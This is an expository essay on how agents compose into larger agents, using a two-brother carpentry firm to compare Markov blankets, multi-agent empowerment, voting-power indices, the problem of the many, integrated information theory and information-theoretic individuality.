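The theory marks off an agent from its environment with a *Markov blanket*, a set of states that separates the inside statistically from the outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside:

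p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket).

*Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (2020) divides the blanket into sensory states, which affect the inside without being affected by it, and active states, which affect the outside without being affected by it. The elder brother's sensory states might be the signals from his eyes and ears, and his active states the commands to his muscles.

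This definition has no size requirement. *An active inference model of collective intelligence* (2021) concludes that, in theory, such an agent could consist of smaller ones and also be part of a larger one. However, we can't always draw a blanket around several agents. De Vries argues that we can describe coupled agents as a single higher-level agent "under suitable coupling and coarse-graining conditions", and gives a team of football-playing robots as an example.

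#### Grouping the brothers

For the brothers' firm, such conditions have to ensure that nothing outside affects the inside except through the firm's blanket. What the brothers say to each other across the workbench becomes part of the inside, and the blanket consists of the states through which they deal with everyone else, as when one of them reads a customer's letter or loads the van. Suppose damp air warps the timber before either brother notices. The state of the timber then depends on the weather, even if we know everything the brothers have seen and done. We would have to include the timber in the blanket or accept that the firm, as we described it, doesn't have one.

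*Coarse-graining* means replacing many details with a summary, such as the firm's order book, stock and bank balance. If the summary and the next customer's letter are enough to predict what the firm does, we can treat the summary as the firm's internal state. If the firm's reply to the same letter also depends on how well the younger brother slept, the summary leaves out something we need, and the firm is not an agent at that level of description, though it may be one at another.

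Grouping agents in this way doesn't yet explain how a firm could act on its members. *Structured Active Inference (Extended Abstract)* (2024) sketches a formal arrangement in which a manager and lower-level agents influence each other. The manager's actions enter the lower agents' models of how their situation changes, and the lower agents' actions enter the manager's inference and choice of policy. Kulveit found this two-way influence missing from social choice theory. But the arrangement requires the manager to be an additional agent, and the brothers' firm has no manager apart from the brothers.

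#### Who draws the blanket

In 2022 Bruineberg and co-authors objected that the modeller supplies the statistical boundary all this relies on. *Environment-Centric Active Inference* (2024), which uses the theory, similarly notes that a living organism has more than one Markov blanket and that the researcher must design the model's blanket to suit the purpose. In a standard experiment with a rat in a T-shaped maze, modellers begin with the rat because they already regard it as the agent.

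A small calculation shows how much the choice of variables matters. Suppose that customers want tables half the time and chairs the other half. The order letter matches what they want nine times in ten, and the brothers follow it nine times in ten. If the letter is an order for tables, the brothers make tables with probability 0.9, whatever the customers want. The letter can therefore serve as a blanket between the workshop and the customers.

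Now suppose our model records only that a letter came. The brothers make what customers want if both steps go right or both go wrong, which has probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Now, learning that customers want tables raises the probability that the brothers make them from 0.50 to 0.82. The letter no longer separates the two sides, although nothing in the workshop has changed.

Adding detail can give us too many blankets. If the elder brother copies each letter into the order book and both men work only from the book, then the letter and the book each separate the workshop from the customers. The statistics don't determine which of them is the firm's boundary, or whether the saw belongs to one brother, both or neither.

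*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) suggests, as a partial answer, testing real systems for the required independence. Such a test can show that a proposed boundary is wrong, as it would for the firm with the damp timber, so the modeller can't choose just any boundary. But the test needs a starting list of variables, as the causal definition of an agent did, and several boundaries may pass it.

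The test may also be too easy to pass. The same work argues that states inside a Markov blanket look as if they are inferring what lies outside, and applies this to all stationary processes with such a blanket (stationary processes are those whose statistics don't change over time). A capped bottle of water that has stood in a room for weeks arguably qualifies. The glass separates the water from the air, and the water's temperature follows the room's as if it were an estimate. As with Dennett's lectern, calling the water an agent adds little to our ability to predict it.

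### Measured against Kulveit's list

All three accounts make the whole the same type of object as the part, although nested active inference does so only when the group has a suitable blanket and summary. They differ more on Kulveit's other two requirements:

| | Conflict between levels | Goals and beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian frames | can show a loss of options | neither |
| Pooled distributions | can show that a whole gains while a part loses | both, usually in the same numbers |
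| Nested active inference | allows influence in both directions | both, with goals as fixed predictions |

Kulveit's cult is a harder test than it looks in the table. If a convert's distribution has become identical to the cult's, the formula of Lee and colleagues gives a gain of exactly zero, so the convert appears neither better nor worse off for belonging. To detect a loss, we would have to score the cult by what the convert wanted before joining, and the theory gives no reason to prefer those earlier wishes. Cartesian frames can detect some losses that this formula misses, even though they don't include goals. If the convert can no longer leave or see old friends, the rows for those options have disappeared, and the convert is an additive sub-agent of the person who joined. But if the convert could leave and never wants to, the rows are still there and the frame shows no loss.

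The wish for loyal employees raises a different problem. We could include "the younger brother stays" among the outcomes and let the firm give it a high probability. But if the firm's distribution is pooled from its members', the brothers' distributions must produce this wish. Active inference might do better, because a firm could have its own prediction that the younger brother will stay and act to make it true, for example by raising his pay. We would still have to show where in the firm that prediction is, and that it isn't just the elder brother's.

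Kulveit claims only that active inference looks like a better starting point than the alternatives, not that it meets his requirements yet. De Vries also makes a theoretical case, without benchmarking the approach against existing methods. For now, Cartesian frames are the clearest way to describe what the brothers' firm can do, and pooled distributions roughly describe what it favours. Combining them would require a rule for turning preferences over outcomes into choices among rows, and neither account includes one.

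## How the influence of parts and wholes adds up

Even if we can't say what the brothers' firm wants, we can ask how much of its influence comes from each brother. Measuring each man's influence separately and adding the results can give a total that is too high or too low.

### One saw and two keys

Suppose each brother can either cut planks today or not, and we measure influence by empowerment, the most information an agent's actions can carry into its later situation. If the younger stays away from the saw, the elder can bring about two outcomes, which gives him 1 bit. The younger also has 1 bit if the elder stays away. With a saw each, they could produce four combinations, or 2 bits. But they share one saw, so only three outcomes are possible: the elder cuts, the younger cuts or nobody does. Together they therefore have log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Their separate figures add up to more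 than this because each assumes the saw is free.

Now suppose the firm keeps its cash in a box that opens only if both brothers turn their keys. Together they can open the box or leave it shut, so the pair has 1 bit of influence. If we assume for each brother that the other does nothing, each has 0 bits, because neither can open the box alone. If we assume instead that the other is turning his key, each has 1 bit, and the sum is 2 bits, which is more than the pair has.

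So the influence a brother brings to the firm depends on what we assume the other is doing, and that assumption is part of the baseline. Likewise, if the younger has already taken the saw for the day, the elder's influence over the cutting drops from 1 bit to 0.

A group can also have less influence than any one of its members would have alone. *Learning to Choose* (2026) defines empowerment for a whole pipeline of AI agents. If one agent misreads or ignores what it receives, even a good original choice no longer determines the result. In the workshop, the elder might choose between tables and chairs and tell the younger, who mishears one time in ten and then cuts the wrong parts one time in ten. Either fault alone would leave a capacity of 0.53 bits. With both, the younger makes the right furniture with probability 0.82, as in the earlier example of the order letters, and the capacity falls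 to 0.32 bits.

### Agents that interfere with one another

Shah and colleagues extend empowerment to many agents by treating each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state and everyone else's actions as noise. In the simplest case, with one quantity per agent and bell-shaped noise, the formula is

empowerment = ½ log₂(1 + S / (N + I)),

where S is the strength of the agent's own effect, N is the noise in its sensor and I is the interference from the others. If S is 3 and N is 1, an agent has 1 bit when nobody interferes and half a bit when I is 2.

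For more complicated systems, the calculation starts with what would happen if no agent acted, then finds how a small push by each agent would change every agent's later state. Each agent has a limited budget for its pushes and divides it among them to get the most empowerment given the current noise. This changes the noise for the other agents, so the calculation is repeated for each agent in turn until it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could gain by changing only its own division.

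In the simulations, each agent then chooses the action that leads to the state where its empowerment is highest. The method treats the other agents as active when it measures an agent's empowerment, but holds their actions at zero when it selects that agent's next move. This is a reasonable shortcut, but it means the agents don't plan for one another's moves.

One simulation joins the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each agent can twist only its own pendulum's hinge, and its empowerment measures only its influence over that pendulum's angle. Balancing upright gives high empowerment because a small twist then has a large effect. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one down through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright, though generally with less empowerment than a dominant agent had. Neither got upright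 with less than about 0.5 units of torque.

The left-hand agent gained influence without becoming stronger itself when the right-hand agent acted to increase the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left-hand agent then got its pendulum upright in many cases where it couldn't have done so alone, and it needed less torque when the right-hand agent had more.

The other simulation is a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to line up with their neighbours. When the agents followed only this tendency, they soon all faced the same way. The flock's *order parameter*, which is 1 when all headings are the same and near 0 when they cancel out, approached 1, while the agents' average empowerment fell steadily. When each agent also steered to increase its own empowerment, the agents settled into two streams moving in opposite directions. The order parameter stayed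 near 0, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

In a flock of 100 agents, 99 acted to increase the empowerment of one leader. They lined up with one another, and the leader moved the opposite way. The leader's empowerment rose as the others gave up their own freedom to turn.

These results depend on which outcomes count. Shah and colleagues contrast them with earlier simulations by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, in which each agent tried to keep as many different future views open as possible. Those agents stayed together and faced the same way, while agents that tried to control their own headings split into two streams.

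The averages also don't measure how much influence the flock has as a whole. An aligned flock might be able to turn together and go anywhere, even though each bird has little influence on its direction. Measuring the flock's influence would require treating all 125 agents' actions as one signal, as we did with the two keys, and the paper doesn't report that figure. It does hypothesize that groups whose members have high empowerment are especially easy to steer, and compares them with ants carrying a load, where one ant that knows the way can redirect the rest.

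### The chance of being pivotal

Voting is a simpler case because we can calculate members' influence exactly. In *Voting Power Measurement*, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) trace the first scientific treatment of voting power to the geneticist Lionel Penrose, who wrote in 1946 with the new United Nations in mind. The American lawyer John Banzhaf, unaware of Penrose's work, arrived at much the same idea in the 1960s. The theory covers only one yes-or-no question at a time, so it doesn't address the inconsistent group views that majority votes on connected questions can produce.

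A member is *pivotal* if changing their vote would change the result. The Penrose measure, also known as the absolute Banzhaf measure, is the probability of being pivotal when everyone votes by tossing a fair coin. In a committee of three that decides by majority, a member is pivotal when the other two disagree, which happens in two of the four equally likely cases, so each member's measure is 1/2. If the decision must be unanimous, a member is pivotal only when both others vote yes, so the measure is 1/4.

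Penrose began with how often a member is on the winning side, but that figure includes luck. Someone whose vote never matters still wins half the time. If p is the probability of being pivotal, a member wins every time they are pivotal and half the rest of the time, so

probability of winning = p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2.

Doubling a member's probability of winning and subtracting 1 removes the effect of luck and gives p, the member's power. A member of the majority committee wins three times in four, so their power is 1/2.

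We can also express voting power in bits, but even when everyone votes at random, the figure depends on whether we know how the others voted. If we do, a member's vote can give us 1 bit of information about the result when the member is pivotal and none otherwise, so the average is p bits, or half a bit in the majority committee. If we don't, the other votes act as noise, as in the simulations of Shah and colleagues. The committee's result then matches the member's vote three times in four, and the capacity is 0.19 bits.

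The cash box with two keys is a unanimous committee of two, so each brother has a power of 1/2. This figure doesn't distinguish stopping something from making it happen. The sociologist James Coleman proposed measuring the two separately. If the box opened, each brother was pivotal, because he could have kept it shut. If it stayed shut, the elder was pivotal only if the younger had turned his key, which happened in one of the three equally likely cases. The elder's power to prevent is therefore 1, and his power to initiate is 1/3.

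Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, take their main example from the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union. In 1958, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg could change the outcome only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour. That was impossible because each had an even number of votes, so Luxembourg had no voting power.

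The same council shows why we can't add voting power. France and Germany each had a power of 0.3125 and Belgium had 0.1875, for a total of 0.8125. If the three had agreed always to vote together, their bloc would have had ten votes. Nothing could have passed without the bloc, and it would have needed two more votes to pass anything. The other three countries could have voted in eight ways, and in six of these they would have supplied at least two votes in favour, so the bloc's power would have been 6/8, or 0.75. The sum is too high because more than one country can be pivotal in the same vote.

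In other groups, the sum of the members' individual powers is too low. If a decision requires all four people to agree, each has a power of 1/8. Three of them who always vote together are pivotal whenever the fourth says yes, so their joint power is 1/2, more than the 3/8 we get by adding their individual powers.

### Votes within votes

Suppose the firm's trade association has nine members in three separate committees of three. Each committee decides by majority, and a proposal passes if at least two committees approve it. A member affects the final result only if both of these things happen:

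- The other two people on the member's committee disagree, which has probability 1/2.
- The other two committees disagree, which also has probability 1/2.

Different people's coin tosses settle these questions, so we can multiply the probabilities:

1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

If all nine voted together instead, a member would be pivotal when the other eight split four to four, which happens in 70 of 256 cases, or about 27%. Dividing the members into committees therefore lowers everyone's power slightly, from 70/256 to 64/256, because a member can be outvoted at two levels. In *Voting Power with District Plus At-Large Representation*, Miller (2008) compares ways of electing a candidate using the same nine voters in three districts. He finds that each voter's power rises as the overall vote is given more weight.

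The multiplication also requires each committee to be as likely to approve a proposal as to reject it. Three-member committees that decide by majority meet this condition. If each committee had to be unanimous, it would approve only one proposal in eight, and the other two committees would disagree with probability 7/32 instead of 1/2. A member's power would then be 1/4 × 7/32, or about 0.055.

*Compound voting and the Banzhaf index* treats the product rule as a basic requirement. It proves that only the Banzhaf index satisfies this rule along with two other requirements. The first is that no member has negative power and at least one has positive power. The second is that when winning combinations are added, the change in members' power depends only on the combinations added.

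The main alternative, the *Shapley–Shubik index*, fails this requirement. It estimates each member's share of a fixed prize for winning, so the shares always add up to 1. As *The algebraic structures of social organizations* (2025) notes, Lloyd Shapley saw that his measure doesn't combine consistently across levels.

We can check this with a committee of three people whose decision counts as one vote. Two independent voters cast the other two votes, and a majority of the three votes decides. To calculate the index, we let the five people say yes in random order and count how often each person's yes secures a win. The three votes are equal, so each gets 1/3, and each committee member gets 1/3 within the committee. Multiplying these gives each member 1/9, or 0.11, but calculating the index directly for all five people gives each member 0.13. With the Penrose measure, both methods give 1/4.

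Felsenthal and Machover argue that people confused these two ideas for decades and treated influence as a prize to share out. The brothers can divide the firm's profit into shares that add up to the whole, but they can't divide its influence that way.

### One person on two committees

If one person, C, sits on two of the association's committees, there are eight people instead of nine. The committees are then {A, B, C}, {C, D, E} and {F, G, H}. C votes the same way on both committees, and everyone's vote is still a coin toss.

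We measure C's power by whether C decides each committee's vote. C decides the first committee's vote if A and B disagree, and the second's if D and E disagree.

- Both pairs disagree with probability 1/4. C then controls two of the three committees and always settles the result.
- Exactly one pair disagrees with probability 1/2. C controls one committee and matters only if the other two committees disagree, which has probability 1/2. This contributes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
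- Neither pair disagrees with probability 1/4, and C's vote changes nothing.

C's total is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

A is pivotal in the first committee when B and C disagree, which has probability 1/2. The first committee's decision then determines the result if the second and third committees disagree. F, G and H vote independently of everyone else, so whatever the second committee decides, the third disagrees with it half the time. A's power is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the same reasoning gives 1/4 for B, D and E.

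For F, the calculation changes. F is still pivotal in the third committee half the time, but the first two committees now disagree less often. Suppose C votes yes. The first committee approves unless both A and B vote no, so it approves with probability 3/4, and so does the second. They disagree with probability

2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8.

The answer is the same if C votes no. F's power is therefore 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16, and so is G's and H's.

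| | Nine people on separate committees | C on two committees |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| A, B, D and E | 1/4 each | 1/4 each |
| F, G and H | 1/4 each | 3/16 each |

F, G and H have lost influence although their own committee's members and rules have not changed. Nobody has gained what they lost. C's 1/2 equals the combined influence of the two people who used to hold those seats. The total for the association falls from 2.25 to 2.06.

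When two agents overlap, the shared part can change the influence of a third agent that doesn't contain it. *Composition independence in compound games* proposes the requirement that a voter's power not depend on how people vote in other constituencies. This requirement is sensible when the constituencies are separate, but F's loss shows that we can't simply extend it to committees that share members.

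Miller found a similar problem on a larger scale. In his example, 100,035 voters live in 45 districts with one electoral vote each, and the winner of the overall vote gets six more. If each person casts separate ballots for the district and overall contests, adding the two routes to influence gives a voting power of 0.00294. But if one ballot counts in both contests, they are no longer independent. Miller simulated 1.2 million random elections for this case, and a typical voter was pivotal in 2,970 of them, a voting power of about 0.00248. A simple majority vote of everyone would give 0.00252, so the mixed system gives voters slightly more power than a simple majority vote when they cast separate ballots, but slightly less when they cast only one.

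A voter who can swing their district but not the overall vote affects the outcome when the other electoral votes are tied at 25 each. This requires one candidate to win the overall vote while the other leads 25 to 19 in the remaining districts. Such splits are less common when the same ballots decide both the district results and the overall vote.

### When votes aren't random

All these figures assume that people vote by tossing coins, which real voters don't do. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this assumption against election results. If all n voters in a large electorate tossed coins, the typical percentage margin and the probability that one vote was pivotal would both be proportional to 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of voters in a state would therefore halve each voter's chance of deciding the state's result.

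In US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the margin in a state, as a share of the vote, was roughly proportional to n^−0.16, where n is the number of voters. Random voting predicts an exponent of −0.5, and an exponent of 0 would mean the margin doesn't depend on size. The exponents for other American and European elections were also closer to 0 than to −0.5. If the margin doesn't depend on size, a voter's chance of being pivotal falls roughly as 1/n, so a voter in a state with four times as many voters has about a quarter of the chance, rather than the half that random voting predicts.

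Gelman and colleagues attribute the difference to swings in opinion that move many voters at once. To test this, they removed the national swing from the presidential results, then removed state and regional swings by assigning congressional districts to states at random. The fitted exponent was then −0.494, almost exactly what random voting predicts.

The usual reply is that voting power describes the voting rules, not the particular voters. Felsenthal and Machover accept that it doesn't describe the actual influence of known people on known issues. They compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which doesn't guarantee that people end up equal. Someone writing a constitution doesn't know who will hold the seats or what they will want, so they need to know how much power the rules alone would give each seat.

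This is a good defence of the Luxembourg example. The country's vote could not have mattered however anybody voted, which was useful to know before signing the treaty. But ignorance about voters doesn't require us to treat their votes as independent coin tosses. With a million voters, that assumption implies about a 95% chance that the result falls within a tenth of a percentage point of an even split, which is a surprisingly confident prediction to make without knowing anything about the voters. Gelman and colleagues point out that we can instead be uncertain about which way the whole electorate leans, and this gives the 1/n rule without looking at any particular election. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* notes more generally that these indexes look like mathematical definitions but depend on a statistical model of how people vote.

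The choice of model matters in small groups too. Suppose the brothers take on a third partner and decide everything by majority. The rules give each of the three a power of 1/2. But the new partner never changes a decision if the brothers always vote together, and he makes every decision if they always disagree. A lawyer drafting the partnership agreement should probably use the figure of 1/2, while the new partner would learn more about his influence from how often the brothers agree.

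## Agents that share parts, and how many to count

The trade association clearly had eight members, even though one person sat on two of its committees, because we counted people rather than seats. If an agent is anything that influences outcomes, it is much harder to say what we should count.

### One carpenter or very many

Suppose the elder brother is sitting at his bench with the notebook in which he writes down customers' measurements. A short argument suggests that he has company:

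1. Whatever influences outcomes is an agent.
2. The elder brother influences outcomes.
3. So does the elder brother together with his notebook, and so does all of him except one hair.
4. These are three different things, because no two of them have exactly the same parts.
5. So at least three agents are sitting at the bench.

We wrote "at least" in the last line because we could have left out a different hair, or several. If we consider only 1,000 of his hairs and can leave out any combination of them, we get 2^1000 candidates, a number with 302 digits.

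A stricter first premise doesn't help much. The carpenter minus one hair can bring about all the same outcomes as the whole carpenter, so he has the same empowerment, and he would still turn right at the junction if the timber yard moved. The causal models of Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem only because whoever built the model had already decided to treat the carpenter as one thing, with a variable for his choice and none for his hair.

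Philosophers know this as the problem of the many. Unger introduced it in *The problem of the many* (1980), and Peter Geach published a similar puzzle the same year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* points out that it arises for anything without sharp borders. A cloud, for example, has thousands of droplets at its edge that are neither clearly part of it nor clearly outside it. The core plus any selection of those droplets looks like a cloud and may produce rain as a cloud does.

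Lewis (1993), in *Many, but Almost One*, discussed a cat called Tibbles, alone on a mat. If we ignore any one of Tibbles's 1,000 hairs, what remains still seems to be a cat, so there are apparently 1,001 cats on the mat. Lewis gave two replies, which *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many* (2014) compares. One is that only one of the candidates is a cat, but it is indeterminate which. The other is that they are all cats, but so nearly identical that they are almost one.

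The first reply fits the way we talk. Wherever we draw the elder brother's outline, there is one man inside it, so it is true that one man is sitting at the bench. But this works because we don't apply the word "man" to two things that overlap almost completely. The phrase "whatever influences outcomes" has no such restriction. If we add one, it may exclude the firm along with the extra carpenters, because the firm also overlaps both brothers.

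The second reply makes overlap a matter of degree. The man with all his hair and the man without one hair are almost identical, while two brothers who share a saw are almost entirely distinct. Hawley concludes in *Almost Identical, Almost Innocent* that partial identity was an important defence for Lewis against the charge of believing in too many things. For agents, however, the amount of shared matter is a poor guide to how many to count. If the elder brother weighs 80 kilograms and his notebook weighs 200 grams, he makes up more than 99% of the pair's weight, yet without the notebook he may be unable to make a table to anybody's measurements.

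In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries and trusts. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so his beliefs are partly in the notebook. The brothers could differ in the same way if the younger kept all his measurements in his head. But Clark and Chalmers extended Otto's boundary to include the notebook, and didn't conclude that there were two Ottos, one with it and one without. The argument about the bench needs both the larger agent and the smaller one.

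### Counting them all

Trim accepts the conclusion, or something close to it. He describes outcome influencing systems as "densely venn", meaning that a diagram of them would have too many overlapping circles to draw. The brothers, their roles, the shared saw and the firm would be only a few of those circles.

The best argument for this view is that the circles are useful for different purposes. If we want to know who can cut wood, we need a circle that includes the saw. If we want to know who will be unhappy in ten years, we need one around the whole man, not his role. The systems may also have different goals, as when a job harms the worker who does it. Leaving out one of the circles would then hide a conflict, and there is no obvious principle for choosing which to leave out.

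The drawback is that the number of agents is no longer informative. If we treat the two brothers and the saw as indivisible, there are seven ways to pick one or more of them. Adding the notebook brings this to 15, and adding the van brings it to 31. A count that roughly doubles when the firm buys a van isn't useful to someone asking how many agents work there.

One of Trim's readers accepted that a person and the same person with a notebook and pen are in some sense distinct, but doubted that the second was worth recognising separately in practice. Trim's view can accommodate part of this doubt if we count agents by their influence instead of their parts. The man with all his hair and the man without one hair make the same difference to every outcome we are likely to record, so we can treat them as one agent, just as Garrabrant and colleagues treat matching rows of a table as one option.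 This means rejecting the fourth premise, which seems right for anyone who defines agents by influence.

It doesn't merge the man with the man and his notebook, because the notebook makes a difference. *Notes on Compositional Agency* reports a suggestion by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that a part should count as a sub-agent only if it has situational awareness, meaning roughly that it responds to its place in the wider world in ways that serve its purposes. The younger brother, as part of the firm, passes this test, and so does the man, but the notebook fails it. The test only restricts which parts are agents, though, so we still have to decide whether the man and notebook together make up a second agent.

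### Keeping only the strongest

Integrated information theory (IIT), which began as a theory of consciousness, has a rule against overlap. It uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how much a system's parts constrain one another in ways that are lost when the parts are taken separately. When candidate systems overlap, the *exclusion rule* keeps only the one with the highest Φ.

Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, apply the theory to a simulated agent that has to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others, which it does correctly 97.7% of the time. The agent has two sensors, two motors and three hidden elements between them, A, B and C, each of which is either on or off. The calculation goes as follows:

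1. Choose a candidate, such as A, B and C together, and hold everything else in its current state.
2. Put the candidate into each of its possible states and record what happens next.
3. For every combination of elements in the candidate, work out how much its current state reveals about the candidate's previous and next states, beyond what the combination's parts reveal separately. For example, if B is off, C will be on next with probability 0.75. If we also know that A is on, it is certain that B and C will both be on.
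4. Disable the connections from one part of the candidate to the rest and repeat the third step. Try every such cut. The change made by the least damaging cut is Φ.
5. Do the same for other candidates and keep the one with the highest Φ.

The fourth step is to find the weakest point, because something that can be cut in two without loss is not a single system. Suppose the elder brother only gives orders and the younger only carries them out. No connection runs from the younger to the elder, so a cut in that direction changes nothing and the pair has a Φ of zero. The simulated agent's sensors and motors are excluded for the same reason. Signals run from the sensors to the hidden elements and on to the motors, but never directly back. Albantakis and colleagues therefore treat A, B and C as the agent, and its sensors and motors as part of the environment.

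The theory also compares levels of description. Each of the hidden elements consists of simpler logic gates, 43 in all. When the system is described gate by gate, the least damaging cut affects only two gates and Φ is 0.032. When it is described as three elements, the same cut has wider effects and Φ is higher. The theory therefore selects the coarser description, even though the gates determine everything the three elements do.

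This approach handles the hair convincingly because a hair and a brain barely affect each other, so any candidate that includes both has an obvious weak point. It also gives a reason for its answer, which an appeal to ordinary speech cannot do.

#### The firm against its staff

Albantakis and colleagues don't discuss firms, but we can use made-up numbers to apply the exclusion rule to one. Suppose Φ is 5 for the elder brother, 4 for the younger and 1 for the firm. We keep the elder, exclude the firm because it overlaps him, and then keep the younger, so there are two agents. The firm's real Φ would probably also be lower than either brother's, since two people who talk across a workbench are much less tightly connected than the parts of a brain. If the firm's Φ were 6, it would be the only agent.

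The result is stranger if the firm scores 4.5. The elder still outscores the firm, so the firm is excluded. Nothing else overlaps the younger, so he counts as well. But if the elder's score then falls to 4.4, the firm outscores both brothers and excludes them, and the younger stops being an agent because of a change in the elder.

For consciousness, the theory at least gives a reason for this, which is that each element can contribute its causal power to only one conscious system. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) applies a similar principle within a system, where each mechanism has one definite cause and one definite effect. It isn't obvious why agents should compete in this way, since the elder brother's decision to make a table doesn't reduce the firm's ability to sell it.

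Albantakis and colleagues claim less for their agent than the full rule requires. They show that adding or removing any single element lowers Φ, but mention in a footnote that some smaller group of gates might have a higher Φ. They couldn't rule this out because even 43 gates can form too many groups to check.

Requiring only a local peak in Φ, instead of the highest one, gives the firm a better chance of counting as an agent. If the elements are brain cells, both the elder brother and the firm could be local peaks. Adding one of the younger brother's cells to the elder would lower Φ, and so would removing one cell from the firm. But if the elements are whole people, adding one element, the younger brother, to the elder gives the firm, so they can't both be peaks. Whether the firm and its staff can all be agents therefore depends on the size of the elements.

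#### Constraint is not influence

A more basic difficulty is that Φ doesn't measure influence on the outside world. If we disconnected the simulated agent's motors, it would stop catching blocks, but Φ for A, B and C would stay the same because the motors don't feed directly back into them. A firm in which fifty people just follow one man's orders has a Φ of zero, even if it makes many tables.

The sensors and motors also drop out partly because the candidates don't include the agent's surroundings. When the agent moves, its sensors may register a different part of the scene, so a loop runs from the hidden elements through the motors and the world and back to the sensors. A candidate that included the agent's position could contain that loop. Its Φ might be small, but the one-way argument wouldn't show that it was zero.

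Albantakis and colleagues use a separate measure, α, to find what caused an action. It measures roughly how much more probable an earlier state becomes once we know the later one. If a gate switches on only when both its inputs are on, and we see it on, the probability that both inputs were on rises from 1/4 to 1, and α is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. When the agent moves left, one motor is on and the other is off. At the level of gates, each motor's state has its own cause, but nothing explains why the two occurred together. At the level of whole elements, the combination has its own cause, consisting of one sensor and two hidden elements, with an α of 0.35 bits.

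This is closer to what a definition by influence needs, and it supports the claim that a large-scale system can cause things that its small parts don't cause separately. But the exclusion rule uses Φ to decide where the agent ends, without considering what causes the agent's actions. The cause of the move to the left includes a sensor that is outside the agent according to the Φ calculation.

### Grading candidates by what they carry forward

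In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) look for biological individuals without assuming that individuals have membranes or reproduce. They have in mind cases such as ant colonies, where most workers never breed but the colony persists and adapts. They define an individual as something that carries information about itself from the past into the future. On this definition, individuality comes in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals.

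Let Sₙ be the state of the system at step n, and Eₙ the state of its environment. The information that the two together give about the system's next state splits up in two ways:

I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ, Eₙ) = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ) + I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ)

I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ, Eₙ) = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ) + I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ)

The first line gives the system credit for everything we could have predicted from its own state, and gives the environment only what is left. The second line does the reverse. Krakauer and colleagues take three measures from them:

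- *organismal individuality*, A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ), is how well the system's state predicts its next state
- *colonial individuality*, A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ), is what the system's state adds for somebody who already knows the environment
- *environmental determination*, nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ), is what the environment adds for somebody who already knows the system

Suppose the firm makes either tables or chairs each day, with both equally likely to begin with. Four ways of running it show how the measures differ:

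| How the firm decides | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| It repeats what it made yesterday, whatever customers want | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It follows an order that is random every day | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It switches product if a customer complains, and complaints are random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| It follows customers whose wishes never change | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, neither yesterday's product nor the complaint alone helps predict what the firm will make, but together they determine it. Krakauer and colleagues associate this joint dependence with colonies, and with microbes that adapt by constantly interacting with their surroundings. The names vary somewhat between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, also called *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), the single organism would score highly on A, and the colony on A* − A.

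This approach suits the case of the brothers because a high score for one candidate doesn't lower another's. The elder brother can carry much information about himself into next week, and the firm can do the same through its order book. The scores may also change over time. *Community First Theory* reports measurements of this general kind on *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism. Soon after the cells divided, 97% of them were strongly coupled to their siblings. By the middle phase, when there were eight cells, 27% effectively determined their own futures, and some of the coupling later came back.

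#### The stone in the yard

The main drawback is that A* and A never fall when we enlarge the system. A stone in the yard that could have been in any of eight places and stays where it is has an A* of 3 bits, because its position today perfectly predicts its position tomorrow. A firm that always repeats itself has 1 bit. The firm and the stone together have 4 bits, although they are unrelated.

The 2014 version proposed adding parts to the system until it stopped getting better at predicting its own future. By that rule, the stone becomes part of the firm. The 2020 version acknowledges that the two measures can't fix a boundary and suggests a penalty for size. But a penalty of 1 bit for each added part would still include the stone, which adds 3 bits. Subtracting what the firm and the stone predict separately from the 4 bits they predict together would work better, since it leaves 4 − 1 −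 3 = 0. This measures how much the whole predicts beyond its parts, which moves the theory towards integrated information.

The stone by itself also outscores the firm, which shows that carrying information forward isn't the same as being an agent. Krakauer and colleagues partly anticipate this when they say that a full account would also need some way for the system to correct errors and preserve itself, which a stone doesn't have.

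*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* describes a stricter test based on the same work. A group of species is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything to it makes the prediction worse. This would exclude the stone, provided that the measure of prediction can fall. But it may also rule out nesting. If the elder brother is an individual, adding the younger brother and the saw must make the prediction worse, yet for the firm to be an individual, it must predict itself better than the elder does. They can both qualify only if we test only the addition of one part at a time, which is the same condition that allowed several peaks of Φ.

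Finding the candidates is also a large job. According to *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, a world with n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways. The two brothers, the saw and the customers make four variables, which can be divided in 14 ways, and twenty variables can be divided in more than a million.

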